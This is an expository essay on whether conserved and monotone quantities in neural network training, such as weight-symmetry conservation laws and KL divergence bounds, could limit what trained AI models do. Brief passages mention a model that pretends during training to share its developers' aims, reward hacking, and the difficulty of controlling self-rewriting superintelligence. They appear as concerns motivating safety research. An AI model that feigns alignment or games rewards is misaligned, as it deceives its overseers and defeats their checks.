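# Conserved and monotone quantities in neural networks, and whether they can limit what a trained network does

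## What makes a physical law a guarantee, and what would be one for a neural network

A conserved quantity is a number computed from a system's state that stays the same as the system changes. Energy is the standard example. A monotone quantity is a number computed from the state that can change in only one direction. The total entropy of an isolated system is monotone because it can never fall. Together, these facts about energy and entropy limit even machines that nobody has built yet. An engine that draws heat at 500 K and gives off waste heat at 300 K can turn at most 40% of the heat into work, whatever its materials or design.

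Neural networks, the trainable programs behind current AI systems, also have conserved and monotone quantities. Some researchers hope that one of these will limit what a trained network can do, much as energy and entropy limit what an engine can do. They could then rule out some kinds of harm without inspecting the billions of numbers inside the network.

### The Carnot limit and its three parts

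An engine draws 1,000 joules from a hot reservoir at 500 K and releases waste heat to a cold one at 300 K. The hot reservoir loses entropy equal to the heat divided by the temperature, which is 1,000/500 = 2 joules per kelvin. The engine returns to its starting state at the end of each cycle, so its own entropy doesn't change. Total entropy cannot fall, so the cold reservoir must gain at least 2 joules per kelvin, which at 300 K takes at least 600 joules of waste heat. Energy is conserved, so at most 400 joules are left for work. In general, the largest fraction of the heat that the engine can turn into work is 1 − T_cold/T_hot.

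If an inventor claims that this engine produces 500 joules of work, the claim implies a total entropy change of −2 + 500/300, or about −0.33 joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot decrease, so one can reject the claim without inspecting the engine. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, Carnot (1824) sought principles this general, which would apply to "all imaginable heat-engines" and not only to steam engines. According to the University of Virginia's *The Laws of Thermodynamics and Limits on Engine Efficiency*, the low limits on efficiency shocked nineteenth-century engineers because no machine design could overcome them.

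The guarantee has three parts: a quantity computed from the state, a set of operations that either leave the quantity unchanged or change it in only one direction, and a link from the quantity to an outcome people care about. For the engine, the link is a short calculation of work, in joules, from entropy.

Lieb and Yngvason give a careful account of the allowed operations in *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*. They call a state Y adiabatically accessible from a state X if some device, together with a weight that may rise or fall, can take the system from X to Y and then return to its own initial state. From six axioms about this relation, plus the assumption that any two states in question are comparable, they prove that an entropy function S exists, with S(X) ≤ S(Y) exactly when Y is accessible from X. For example, releasing the piston on a cylinder of hydrogen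 lets the gas expand violently into a larger volume. A weight can push the gas back to its original volume, but the gas then has more energy than it started with, so the original state is not accessible from the expanded one.

The definition allows a wide range of devices, because only the first and last states matter. The device can be a gorilla jumping up and down on the apparatus, or it can contain a clever scientist who changes strategy during the experiment. This makes thermodynamics an attractive model for AI safety, since the limit does not loosen when the device gets smarter. The limit also holds under repetition, because if no allowed operation can lower the entropy, no sequence of allowed operations can either. However, the device must return to its initial state, so a hidden battery that runs down during the demonstration would void the conclusion.

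Entropy does not automatically carry over from one kind of system to another, even within physics. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) notes that in strongly correlated systems, the usual Boltzmann entropy (the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements) may have the properties Lieb and Yngvason require only in the limit of large systems, or may need a richer description of the state. This caution seems relevant to neural networks because the weights of a trained network depend heavily on one another.

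The link is the easiest of the three parts to lose. Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the energy dissipated by every irreversible bit operation, and it applies to the chips that run a language model. But as Gamal Eldin (2026) points out in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, the hardware neither rewards accuracy nor penalises confabulation. So the law holds and its quantity is well defined, but it implies nothing about whether the model's next sentence is true.

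### Weights, training and behaviour

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. It maps an input x to an output f_θ(x). In a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the model writes by repeatedly drawing from these probabilities. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss L(θ), which measures how badly the outputs fit the training data. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases.

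Gradient flow is an idealised form of training in which the weights slide continuously along minus the gradient:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

Theorists like it because calculus applies directly. Real training takes finite steps. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses the gradient on a random batch B of examples and a step size η:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L_B(θ_old).

The difference between gradient flow and gradient descent with finite steps matters even with a single weight and no randomness. Suppose the loss is θ²/2, so that the gradient is θ, and training starts at θ = 1. Under gradient flow the weight decays as e^(−t) and never crosses zero. Steps of size 0.1 give 0.9, then 0.81, and the weight also shrinks toward zero without crossing it. Steps of size 2.5 give −1.5, then 2.25, and the loss grows without limit. A theorem about gradient flow may therefore be false for an actual training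 run.

A quantity can also constrain the path of training without constraining how the finished network behaves. For example, a toy network with two weights, a and b, might compute a·b·x. The weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give 6x, so no user could tell the two networks apart, but a quantity computed from the weights may well differ between them. The quantities that training conserves because of symmetries in the weights have this problem.

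Knowing a network's loss is not enough to predict what it will do. Hoogland (2025), in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, gives two reasons. Two models can reach the same loss by different means, and two models that behave identically on the training data can behave differently in use. The most worrying case of the second is a model that pretends during training to share its developers' aims.

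Safety-relevant behaviour here means outputs or actions that would cause harm, such as leaking private text from the training data or acting beyond given permission. Hoogland's list of harms already visible in 2025 includes suicides, sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a model scores well by means its designers did not intend. Slow training and poor benchmark scores do not count. A guarantee requires choosing which outputs count as harmful in a given situation, then proving an upper limit on the probability that the model produces any of them. Choosing the outputs is not a mathematical problem. The same paragraph of chemistry may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another, which will be a problem for quantities that do not depend on context.

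### KL divergence and the data-processing inequality

Several of the candidate guarantees compare two probability distributions, for instance the outputs of a new model and those of a trusted older one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)],

with the sum over all outcomes x. Its unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if P gives some probability to an outcome that Q excludes. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

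Suppose that a reference model leaks a private record in 1% of its answers to some prompt and a newly trained model does so in 10%. Counting only "leak" and "no leak", the divergence of the new model from the reference is

0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats.

If both models' outputs pass through the same filter, which catches each leak with probability one half, the leak rates fall to 5% and 0.5%, and the divergence falls to about 0.071 nats.

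This fall is an example of the data-processing inequality, which states that if the same operation, random or not, turns P into P′ and Q into Q′, then D(P′‖Q′) ≤ D(P‖Q). Applying one operation to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. *Data Processing Theorems and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Merhav, 2010) gives a short proof, which treats the operation's input and output as a pair. The operation has the same probabilities in both cases, so they cancel in the ratio inside the logarithm, and the divergence between the pairs equals the divergence between the inputs. The divergence between the pairs also equals the divergence between the outputs plus a term that cannot be negative, so the divergence between the outputs is no larger than the divergence between the inputs.

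The inequality also links divergence to behaviour, because sorting complete answers into harmful and harmless is itself an operation. If someone proves that the new model's full distribution over answers lies within 0.144 nats of the reference, and the reference leaks 1% of the time, then reversing the arithmetic above shows that the new model leaks at most 10% of the time. This guarantee is only relative to the reference, so a small divergence from a bad reference does not guarantee a low leak rate. An operation that swapped the two outcomes would change the leak rates from 10% and 1% to 90% and 99% but leave the divergence at exactly 0.144 nats.

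What makes the theorem so useful is that the operation can be almost anything:

- It can be a training step. Two runs that start from different distributions over weights and then undergo the same randomised update become harder to tell apart. If the runs use different data the operations differ, and the inequality no longer covers the step.
- It can be a layer of the network. Whatever distinguishes two sets of inputs after the tenth layer was already there after the ninth.
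- It can be any later use of an output, such as a summary, a filter or a program that acts on the answer.

So one theorem lies behind results on noisy training, on the passage of inputs through layers and on the distance from a reference model.

Merhav's paper also shows how closely this is related to the second law of thermodynamics. For a system that hops at random among N states with fixed hopping probabilities, the divergence of its distribution P from the uniform distribution is ln N minus the entropy of P. So if the steady state is uniform, a falling divergence means rising entropy. If the steady state is not uniform, entropy can fall, but the divergence from the steady state still never rises, which physicists know as the decrease of free energy. This general form is relevant to noisy training.

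The data-processing inequality holds only when there are no additional information sources, which would act like the hidden battery (*Divergence, Entropy, Information*, 2017). The information theorist Thomas Cover argued that the inequality is a second law for "computationally isolated" systems, which evolve without an external memory. *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (Buscemi, 2016) proved the converse, that a system that is not isolated must violate some data-processing inequality. The proof measures information by the best achievable chance of guessing a message correctly. The converse fails if information is measured by Shannon's conditional entropy, and Buscemi cites a counterexample by Körner and Marton.

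This condition is hard for current AI systems to meet. An agent that searches the web or reads notes it wrote earlier has additional sources of information by design. Counting the notes and search results as part of the state restores the theorem, but the quantity to bound is then a property of the agent and its surroundings together, not the network alone.

### Four tests for a candidate

To limit safety-relevant behaviour, a quantity has to pass four tests.

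1. Its law must hold under what people really do to the network, including training in finite steps and later modification.
2. The quantity must depend on the network's behaviour, and not just on how the weights happen to encode it.
3. Its bound must be tight enough to exclude something that could otherwise occur.
4. It must separate harmful from useful behaviour.

The Carnot limit does very well on the first. Lieb and Yngvason count the entropy principle among the few physical laws that permit no deviation, however tiny. The limit covers every heat engine, but not every machine. A fuel cell produces power with all its parts at one temperature, because it converts chemical energy rather than heat. The second law still restricts fuel cells, but the 40% figure does not apply to them.

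The engine easily meets the dependence condition. What it does is take in heat, give off waste heat and produce work, and the entropy change of the reservoirs follows from these. For networks, it is easy to think of physical-sounding quantities that fail the condition. One is the amount of computation that went into the weights, since a network trained to memorise random labels may have taken a great deal of computation to train and be of no use or danger to anyone.

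The two laws of thermodynamics differ in how tightly they limit an engine's efficiency. Conservation of energy alone gives a limit of 100%, which is true but of little help to an engineer. Entropy lowers the limit to 40%. An ideal reversible engine reaches that limit, but only at zero power, as UNLV's *Carnot engine* explains. Every useful engine therefore runs below the limit, which still sets the practical target for design. A guarantee about a neural network could also be proven but too loose to be of much use, for example that a model leaks private records in at most 99% of its answers.

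The last test, whether the limit rules out the right things, is the difficult one. The Carnot limit passes it for a patent examiner assessing perpetual motion machines, because it rules out 45% efficiency and allows 35%. But it doesn't restrict what the work is used for, and the same 400 joules can pump water out of a mine or drive a warship. For a language model, the purpose and consequences are most of what matters, so a quantity could match the Carnot limit on the other three tests and still do little for safety.

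### Who has compared AI safety with thermodynamics

People compared engines with information long before they worried about AI. Feynman, Leighton and Sands (1964) remark in *The Feynman Lectures on Physics* that Carnot's analysis of engines and Claude Shannon's analysis of information are closely related. In the passage that Buscemi discusses, Cover concluded that a perpetual computer should be impossible.

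Hoogland compares AI safety to the early history of steam power. In 1817 the boiler of a steam packet exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before there was a real theory of heat. Hoogland sees AI at that earlier stage, with guardrails as its safety valves and dangerous-capability evaluations as its pressure tests, and hopes that theory will eventually let us tell a deceptive model from an honest one. The parallel is a good argument for doing theory, but a weaker one for seeking Carnot-style limits, because a limit on efficiency would not have prevented the deaths at Norwich. With the cold side at 300 K, raising the hot side from 500 K to 600 K raises the maximum efficiency from 40% to 50%, so if anything the theory gave engineers a reason to run boilers hotter.

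Other researchers look for an actual physical law. Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, recasts alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, as continuous thermodynamic control. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) starts from conserved quantities and physical flows and aims at a notion of safety that does not depend on a system's architecture or programming, much as Carnot sought a limit that would hold for any heat engine. To guarantee safety, a limit on irreversible information processing would have to imply a limit on some particular harm, and Gamal Eldin's objection suggests that it will not do so by itself.

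Perpetual motion has also served as a metaphor for impossibility, applied both to controlling superintelligence and to superintelligence itself. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy likens controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine" and calls it impossible. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes his reason, which is that a system that rewrites its own code indefinitely would need a guarantee that each new version is just as safe. *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) raises the question of whether the billions now going into superintelligence resemble an investment in cars that need no fuel. Neither comparison establishes impossibility, because a perpetual motion machine is impossible only because it would change a known quantity in a way physical law forbids, and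 neither comparison identifies such a quantity. A monotone quantity could provide the guarantee Yampolskiy describes, since if no permitted rewrite could raise some measure of danger, no series of permitted rewrites could raise it either.

*Interpretability through two lenses*, a post about ways of understanding what goes on inside networks, states the hope most modestly. It describes a second law of thermodynamics for language models as a physicist's dream. In a later comment, the post's author explains that the phrase stood for a general guiding principle, such as "perpetual motion is not possible", and was not meant literally. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) states the hope more confidently. It proposes a quantitative "learning mechanics", in which gradients carry the interactions between weights, data and task as fields carry forces in physics, and lists rigorous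 foundations for AI safety work among its goals. *Interpretability through two lenses* also names conservation laws among the principles worth looking for, and some networks do have them under gradient flow.

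## Quantities conserved in training because of symmetries in the weights

The simplest example is the toy network with two weights that computes f(x) = abx. Its loss depends on the weights only through the product ab. Let g be the slope of the loss as this product increases. By the chain rule, the loss has slope gb in a and slope ga in b, so under gradient flow

da/dt = −gb and db/dt = −ga.

The squares of the weights then change at the rates

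d(a²)/dt = 2a × (−gb) = −2gab and d(b²)/dt = 2b × (−ga) = −2gab.

These rates are equal, so a² − b² keeps its starting value. The training data affect only g, which cancels, so the result holds for any data and any smooth loss.

Suppose training starts from (2, 3), where a² − b² = −5, and the data follow y = 2x. Any weights with ab = 2 fit these data perfectly, but gradient flow can only reach the pair that also has a² − b² = −5, which is about (0.84, 2.39). A network that starts from (1, 6) also computes 6x at first, but has a² − b² = −35 and ends at about (0.34, 5.93). Both trained networks compute 2x, but the conserved quantity determines which of the many equivalent settings of the weights each one reaches.

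Training conserves a² − b² because of a parameter symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the network's function the same. Here the change is to multiply a by some factor and divide b by the same factor. Larger networks have many such symmetries, and most of the known conserved quantities come from them.

### Linear and ReLU layers

The calculation carries over to matrices. Take a network with two linear layers, f(x) = UVᵀx, where U and V each have one column for each of r hidden units. The loss depends on the weights only through the product UVᵀ. If G is the matrix of slopes of the loss with respect to the entries of this product, gradient flow gives

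dU/dt = −GV and dV/dt = −GᵀU,

and UᵀU and VᵀV both change at the rate −(UᵀGV + VᵀGᵀU). Their difference, UᵀU − VᵀV, is therefore constant. It is a symmetric r × r matrix, so it contains r(r + 1)/2 different numbers. Researchers call this property balancedness, because two layers that start with UᵀU = VᵀV stay balanced in this sense. In a deeper linear network it holds for every pair of neighbouring layers.

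Most useful networks are not linear. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias. In a ReLU network, only the diagonal entries of the matrix are conserved. This gives one conserved number per hidden unit: the sum of the squares of its incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. For a unit with incoming weights 3 and 4, no bias and an outgoing weight of 2, the conserved number is 25 − 4 = 21. The off-diagonal entries come from symmetries that mix hidden units with one another, and ReLU breaks those symmetries. Rescaling a unit is still a symmetry. Because max(0, 2z) = 2 max(0, z), and likewise for any positive factor, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by that factor and dividing its outgoing weights by it leaves the network's output unchanged. With three hidden units, the linear network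 conserves six numbers and the ReLU network three.

### Translation, scale and rescale

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) explains many such facts with one argument. If moving the weights in some direction leaves the loss unchanged, the loss has no slope in that direction, so gradient flow never pushes the weights that way. The paper applies this argument to three kinds of symmetry common in real networks.

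| Symmetry | Change that leaves the loss the same | Common cause | Constant under gradient flow | Surface that confines the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Add the same amount to every weight in a group | Softmax | Sum of the weights | Hyperplane |
| Scale | Multiply every weight in a group by the same factor | Batch normalisation | Sum of the squares | Sphere |
| Rescale | Multiply one group by a factor and divide another by it | Linear and ReLU units | Difference between the two sums of squares | Hyperbola |

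Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the scores 0 and 2 give the same probabilities as 5 and 7, about 12% and 88%. Adding the same number to all the weights that connect one input to the softmax scores therefore doesn't change the probabilities, and the sum of those weights stays constant during training.

Batch normalisation subtracts from a unit's input its average over the current batch of examples, then divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the unit's weights doubles the input, the average and the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. The loss gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weight vector. A weight vector that always moves perpendicular to itself keeps the same length, so it stays on a sphere centred at the origin.

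### The exact condition

Symmetries are a good way to find conserved quantities, but we can't tell from symmetries alone whether we have found them all. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) start from the definition instead. In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, they prove that a smooth function h of the weights stays constant during training, for every dataset and every starting point, if and only if the gradient of h is orthogonal to every possible loss gradient at every setting of the weights.

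The proof uses the rate at which h changes under gradient flow, which is −∇h · ∇L. If this rate is zero everywhere, h cannot change. If it is non-zero at some point for some dataset, then by continuity it stays non-zero nearby, and training on that dataset from that point changes h. It is enough to check datasets with a single example, because the gradient for a larger dataset is a sum or average of single-example gradients. For the toy network, ∇h is (2a, −2b) and every loss gradient is a multiple of (b, a), so their dot product is a multiple of 2ab − 2ab, which is zero.

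Requiring a quantity to be conserved on only one dataset is too weak a condition, because near any point where the gradient is not zero, a smooth flow in D dimensions has D − 1 independent conserved functions. Finding them amounts to solving for the training trajectory. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, defend the stricter requirement of conservation on every dataset, arguing that it isolates the effects of the architecture and the training method.

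Which quantities are conserved can also depend on the loss function. For their results on particular networks, Marcotte and colleagues assume that varying the target can make the loss gradient with respect to the output point in any direction. Squared error meets this condition. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, does not, because the components of its gradient with respect to the output scores always sum to zero. This restricts the possible gradients of the loss with respect to the weights, and a conserved quantity's gradient must be orthogonal to all of them. The known laws therefore still hold under cross-entropy, but there may be additional ones, such as the translation law for softmax.

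### How to tell that a list is complete

If a² − b² is constant, then so is its cube, but the cube gives no new information. We therefore count only independent laws, meaning laws whose gradients are linearly independent at every point. A list is complete if no further independent law exists. Every other law is then locally a function of those on the list.

The word "locally" is necessary even for the toy network. When a² − b² = −5, b² is at least 5, so b cannot cross zero and its sign is also constant. But a² − b² does not determine that sign, since it has the same value at (2, 3) and (2, −3). As Tran and colleagues point out, the hyperbola has two separate branches, and a conserved function may take a different value on each.

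Suppose that a network has D weights and that the possible loss gradients at some point span r directions. A conservation law's gradient must be perpendicular to all of them, so there are at most D − r independent laws. There may be fewer, because a law that holds for every dataset must also hold when the dataset changes during training. Alternating between datasets can move the weights in directions outside the span of those gradients. Similarly, a car cannot slide directly sideways, but a driver can move it sideways into a parking space by alternating between steering and rolling.

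The Lie bracket of two vector fields measures this extra movement. If a point follows the first field for a short time, then the second, then the first backwards, then the second backwards, it ends up slightly displaced in the direction of the bracket. To count the conservation laws, we add the brackets to the original fields, then the brackets with those, and so on until the number of independent directions stops growing. Marcotte and colleagues prove that if this number stops at R at a given point and at all nearby points, there are exactly D − R independent laws near that point.

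For the toy network, D is 2, there is one direction, and the bracket of a field with itself is zero, so there is 2 − 1 = 1 law and a² − b² is the complete list. In a ReLU network with two layers and no biases, the brackets add no directions, and the count confirms that there is only one law per hidden unit. This holds if no unit has all its incoming or all its outgoing weights at zero, and no two units switch on along the same boundary. With two linear layers, the first round of brackets adds directions but the second does not, and UᵀU − VᵀV is again the complete list.

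Training can conserve many quantities without limiting which functions a network can learn. For example, two linear layers with one input, one output and ten hidden units compute f(x) = (u·v)x, where u and v are vectors of ten weights each. The gradient of any loss is a multiple of the vector (v, u), so the 20 weights obey 19 independent conservation laws and can move only along a curve. Unless training starts at a special point such as u = v, the slope u·v takes every real value along that curve, so training can still fit any straight line through the origin.

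### Why Noether's theorem does not carry over

In physics, Noether's theorem gives a conserved quantity for every continuous symmetry of a system that has a Lagrangian, a function from which the equations of motion follow. Rotational symmetry, for example, gives conservation of angular momentum. Kunin and colleagues compare their theorem for neural networks to Noether's, but theirs applies only to symmetries that meet an extra condition, so a symmetry in a network does not guarantee a conserved quantity.

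*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) stresses that gradient flow does not come from a Lagrangian. A symmetry still guarantees that the weights have no velocity along a certain direction χ(θ). A conserved quantity must be a function of the weights themselves, so deriving one from this constraint on their velocity requires a function h whose gradient is χ. Such a function exists locally exactly when ∂χᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂χⱼ/∂θᵢ for every pair of weights.

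For the toy network, the symmetry direction is (a, −b). Both cross-derivatives are zero, and the direction is the gradient of (a² − b²)/2. A rotation of two weights has the direction (−b, a), whose cross-derivatives are unequal (−1 and 1), so no function has it as its gradient. Such a function would have to increase all the way around a circle but return to its starting value. Kunin and colleagues' formula gives a conserved number for a rotation, but that number is zero for all weights, so it carries no information.

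A rotation can still give a conservation law. If a loss depended only on a² + b², training would move the weights straight towards or away from the origin, so their angle would stay constant. The gradient of the angle points along the rotation, but its length shrinks as the weights grow. Whether rescaling a rotation in this way gives a conserved quantity depends on the other directions in which training can move, so the count with Lie brackets is needed.

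Nguyen and Montúfar's main example is f(x) = UVᵀx with 2 × 2 matrices, which has eight weights. The loss gradients span four directions, one for each entry of UVᵀ, which leaves four independent symmetries. Two of these each stretch one column of U and shrink the matching column of V. The third mixes the two columns of each matrix in a way that cancels in the product, and the fourth rotates the columns of both matrices together. The first three symmetries give three conserved quantities, the distinct entries of UᵀU − VᵀV. The rotation gives no additional one, because Lie brackets of the gradient fields raise the number of directions from four to five, leaving only 8 − 5 = 3 independent conservation laws.

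As a result, the laws do not determine where training ends. If both layers start balanced and the target is f(x) = x, U and V can end up as the same rotation matrix, with any angle. All of these end points have UVᵀ equal to the identity and UᵀU − VᵀV = 0. The three laws fix how much each layer stretches its input but not the layer's orientation. For wider layers with r hidden units and matrices of full column rank, there are r² symmetries and r(r + 1)/2 laws, so almost half of the symmetries give no conservation law.

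Conversely, every sufficiently smooth conserved quantity comes from a symmetry, at least locally, because its gradient is always a direction in which the loss does not change. A 2025 survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu listed as an open question whether all conserved quantities come from known symmetries. Nguyen and Montúfar answer that they all come from symmetries, but not necessarily known ones. They give the example f(x) = w₁e^(2w₂)x, for which w₂ − w₁² is conserved. Kunin and colleagues' theorem does not cover this law because the symmetry does not meet the theorem's extra condition.

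### What the parts of a language model conserve

Most modern language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward part, which processes each position separately. Tran and colleagues worked out the conserved quantities for several versions of both parts. They start from the orthogonality condition, which must hold for every input, and use complex analysis to derive equations for h that don't involve the input. In the table, k is the number of columns in each of a head's matrices.

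| Component | Constant under gradient flow | Number of laws |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward with GELU or SiLU | Nothing | 0 |
| Feedforward with SwiGLU | Squared length of a unit's output weights minus that of its ungated input weights | 1 per hidden unit |
| Attention, queries and keys | QᵀQ − KᵀK | k(k + 1)/2 per head |
| The same with rotary encoding | Difference in squared length for each pair of columns | k/2 per head |
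| Attention, values and outputs | VᵀV − OᵀO | k(k + 1)/2 per head |
| Mixture-of-experts gate with softmax | Sum of the gate's rows | 1 per input dimension |

GELU and SiLU are smooth replacements for ReLU, and their smoothness removes all the conservation laws. GELU turns an input of 1 into 0.84 and an input of 2 into 1.95, which is more than twice as much. Scaling the input therefore doesn't scale the output by the same factor, so rescaling the outgoing weights can't cancel a rescaling of the incoming ones. SwiGLU has one conservation law per unit because it multiplies two branches, A·(SiLU(Bx) ⊙ Cx), where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The C branch is linear, so multiplying a row of C by a factor and dividing the matching column of A by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. None of these laws involves the weights in B.

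An attention layer has several heads, each with four matrices. The query and key matrices, Q and K, determine how much each position attends to each other position. The value and output matrices, V and O, determine what information passes between them. The head's output depends on Q and K only through the product QKᵀ, and on V and O only through VOᵀ, so each pair behaves like a two-layer linear network.

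A model also needs information about word order. The original transformer added a fixed vector to the input at each position. This changes only the input, so the conservation laws still hold. Rotary encoding, which many current models use, instead rotates each pair of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. A change of coordinates then cancels only if it commutes with these rotations. This leaves two symmetries for each pair, a rescaling and a rotation, and only the rescaling gives a conservation law. With 128 columns per matrix, the number of query–key laws per head falls from 8,256 to 64.

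A mixture-of-experts layer contains several feedforward networks and a gate that sets how much weight each one gets for a given input. With a softmax gate, adding the same amount to every expert's score doesn't change the gate's output, so the sum of the gate's rows stays constant during training. The SwiGLU conservation laws also hold within each expert. The same quantities are conserved when only the highest-scoring experts are active, as long as at least two are active.

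Tran and colleagues also state that gates built from normalised sigmoids have the same conservation laws as softmax gates, but this cannot be right for the sum of the gate's rows. The gate applies a sigmoid to each score separately and then divides by the total, so adding the same number to every score can change the experts' weights. With scores of 0 and 2, for example, the first expert gets 36% of the weight, and adding 2 to both scores raises its share to 47%. The loss can therefore have a slope in this direction, so training can change the sum.

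### The dispute over attention

It takes only a few lines to verify that the known attention laws hold, but whether there are any others was disputed. In 2025, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré found the complete list for a single attention head and left the case of several heads open. Tran and colleagues then announced a proof for that case.

Nguyen and Montúfar found a gap in the proof, which derives a system of differential equations that every law must satisfy but does not justify the claim that, near ordinary points, every solution is a function of the known laws. They also found that an argument in the 2025 paper by Marcotte and colleagues about what it means for a list of laws to be complete did not establish its conclusion, and they supplied a general proof of that conclusion as well.

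The paper's repair for attention starts from a setting of the weights where all the matrices have full rank and no two heads share the same QKᵀ. A theorem from 2025 then implies that two nearby settings compute the same function only if their products QKᵀ and VOᵀ agree head by head. The layer's conservation laws are therefore just those of the separate products. Each product is a network with two linear layers, for which the list of laws was already complete.

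The new proof also covers grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. In this case, QᵀQ and OᵀO are each replaced by their sums over the heads in the group. The proof doesn't cover rotary encoding, for which the claim of completeness still rests on Tran and colleagues' theorem. That theorem appears to rely on the same disputed step from equations to laws, but a similar repair may well work.

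### Depth and normalisation

A conservation law for one component usually still holds when the component is part of a larger network. It holds as long as the larger network depends on the component only through the function the component computes, which is true of residual connections, gates and ordinary stacking. The same is true of LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method that adds a product AB of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Gradient flow on A and B conserves AᵀA − BBᵀ, whatever the rest of the model looks like.

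Proving that the larger network has no additional laws is much harder. Nguyen and Montúfar prove this when the function of the whole network determines the function of each part. Stacked linear layers don't meet this condition, because many different pairs of matrices have the same product. For L square linear layers of width D, they show only that there are at most (L − 1)D² laws. For ten layers of width 100, this bound is 90,000, while balancedness supplies at most 45,450 laws. Marcotte and colleagues ran the bracket count on a computer for small linear and ReLU networks with more than two layers and found no laws beyond the known ones, but this doesn't prove that larger networks have no others.

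A complete list of conserved quantities is known for one family of deep networks, polynomial networks, in which each hidden unit raises its input to a fixed power p. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that, under a technical condition on the architecture, there is exactly one conserved quantity per hidden unit, which is the squared length of its incoming weights and bias minus p times the squared length of its outgoing weights. For example, a² − 2b² is constant for f(x) = b(ax)². They know of no earlier complete list for a deep architecture.

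Some conservation laws are known for whole transformers, but no one has proved that there are no others. Tran and colleagues' method extends the network's function to complex inputs and compares the points where it becomes infinite. Transformers have normalisation layers before or after each part, which introduce square roots, and dozens of stacked blocks, whose attention layers can introduce exponentials of reciprocals. The comparison does not work with either.

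### A count for one block

Consider a block of width 4,096 with 32 attention heads of size 128, rotary encoding and 11,008 SwiGLU units. Attention has four matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 67 million in all. The feedforward part has three matrices of 4,096 × 11,008, about 135 million. The total is about 202 million weights. The known laws are as follows:

- Queries and keys have 64 laws per head, which makes 2,048.
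- Values and outputs have 128 × 129/2 = 8,256 laws per head, which makes 264,192.
- SwiGLU has one law per hidden unit, which makes 11,008.

The total is 277,248 conservation laws, equal to 0.14% of the number of weights. About 95% of them concern the value and output weights in attention. The feedforward layers contain two thirds of the weights but account for only 4% of the laws. If the model used the original position encoding instead of rotary, the total would rise to 539,392, still under 0.3% of the number of weights.

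The count leaves out the normalisation layers. If each of these multiplies its outputs by trainable factors, every factor has a rescale symmetry with the weights that multiply its output in the next layer. Two such layers would add 8,192 laws to the block, and the share would still round to 0.14%. Unless a great many laws remain undiscovered, gradient flow can move the weights in more than 99.8% of the available dimensions. Real training takes finite steps, so it does not conserve these quantities exactly.

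### Whether symmetric data adds laws

All of these laws hold for every dataset. Real data often has symmetries, and developers sometimes add more by augmentation, for example by including a mirror image of every photograph. If the data always has a certain symmetry, fewer loss gradients are possible, so there may be additional laws. Galley, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026), in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, find that whether there are depends mainly on the loss function.

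With squared error it can happen even in a linear model with three weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Suppose that whenever the data contains an example, it also contains the two cyclic shifts of its inputs with the same label. Split the weights into their average and their deviations from the average. After averaging over the shifts, the loss treats all deviations alike, so gradient flow shrinks them all at the same relative rate. Their ratios are therefore constant, and so is

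(w₁ − w₂)/(w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃).

For the weights (3, 1, 0) this is 2/4 = 0.5. If training halves the weights' deviations from their average and moves the average to 2, the weights become about (2.83, 1.83, 1.33), and the value is still 0.5. As with the angle in the earlier example, the deviations keep their direction while their length changes. Unlike a² − b², this quantity is determined by the function the model computes, because no two settings of the three weights give the same function.

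In a small experiment, Galley and colleagues trained this model on four random examples and all their shifted copies, using gradient descent with a fixed step size. The quantity stayed constant over 150 steps, almost to the computer's numerical precision. Without the shifted copies, it changed by several orders of magnitude more. They found a similar effect in Lightning Attention, a version of attention without softmax, when they augmented the data with random rotations.

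For another class of losses, including the logistic loss used to sort examples into two classes, their result is that a finite group of symmetries in the data adds no conservation laws, except in regions of weight space where the network already has the symmetry or something close to it. The difference comes from the shape of the loss. Squared error has only a linear and a quadratic term, and averaging over the symmetry can remove much of what distinguishes one gradient from another. The logistic loss has infinitely many terms in its power series. By varying the label, one can use these terms to recover the gradient of each transformed example separately, so averaging removes no directions.

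Neither theorem covers language models. Their cross-entropy loss is outside the class in the negative theorem because it depends jointly on the scores of all possible next tokens. But the loss is not a polynomial either, so the negative result seems the better guide to how symmetric data would affect language models.

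## How finite steps, noise, momentum and weight decay break the conserved quantities

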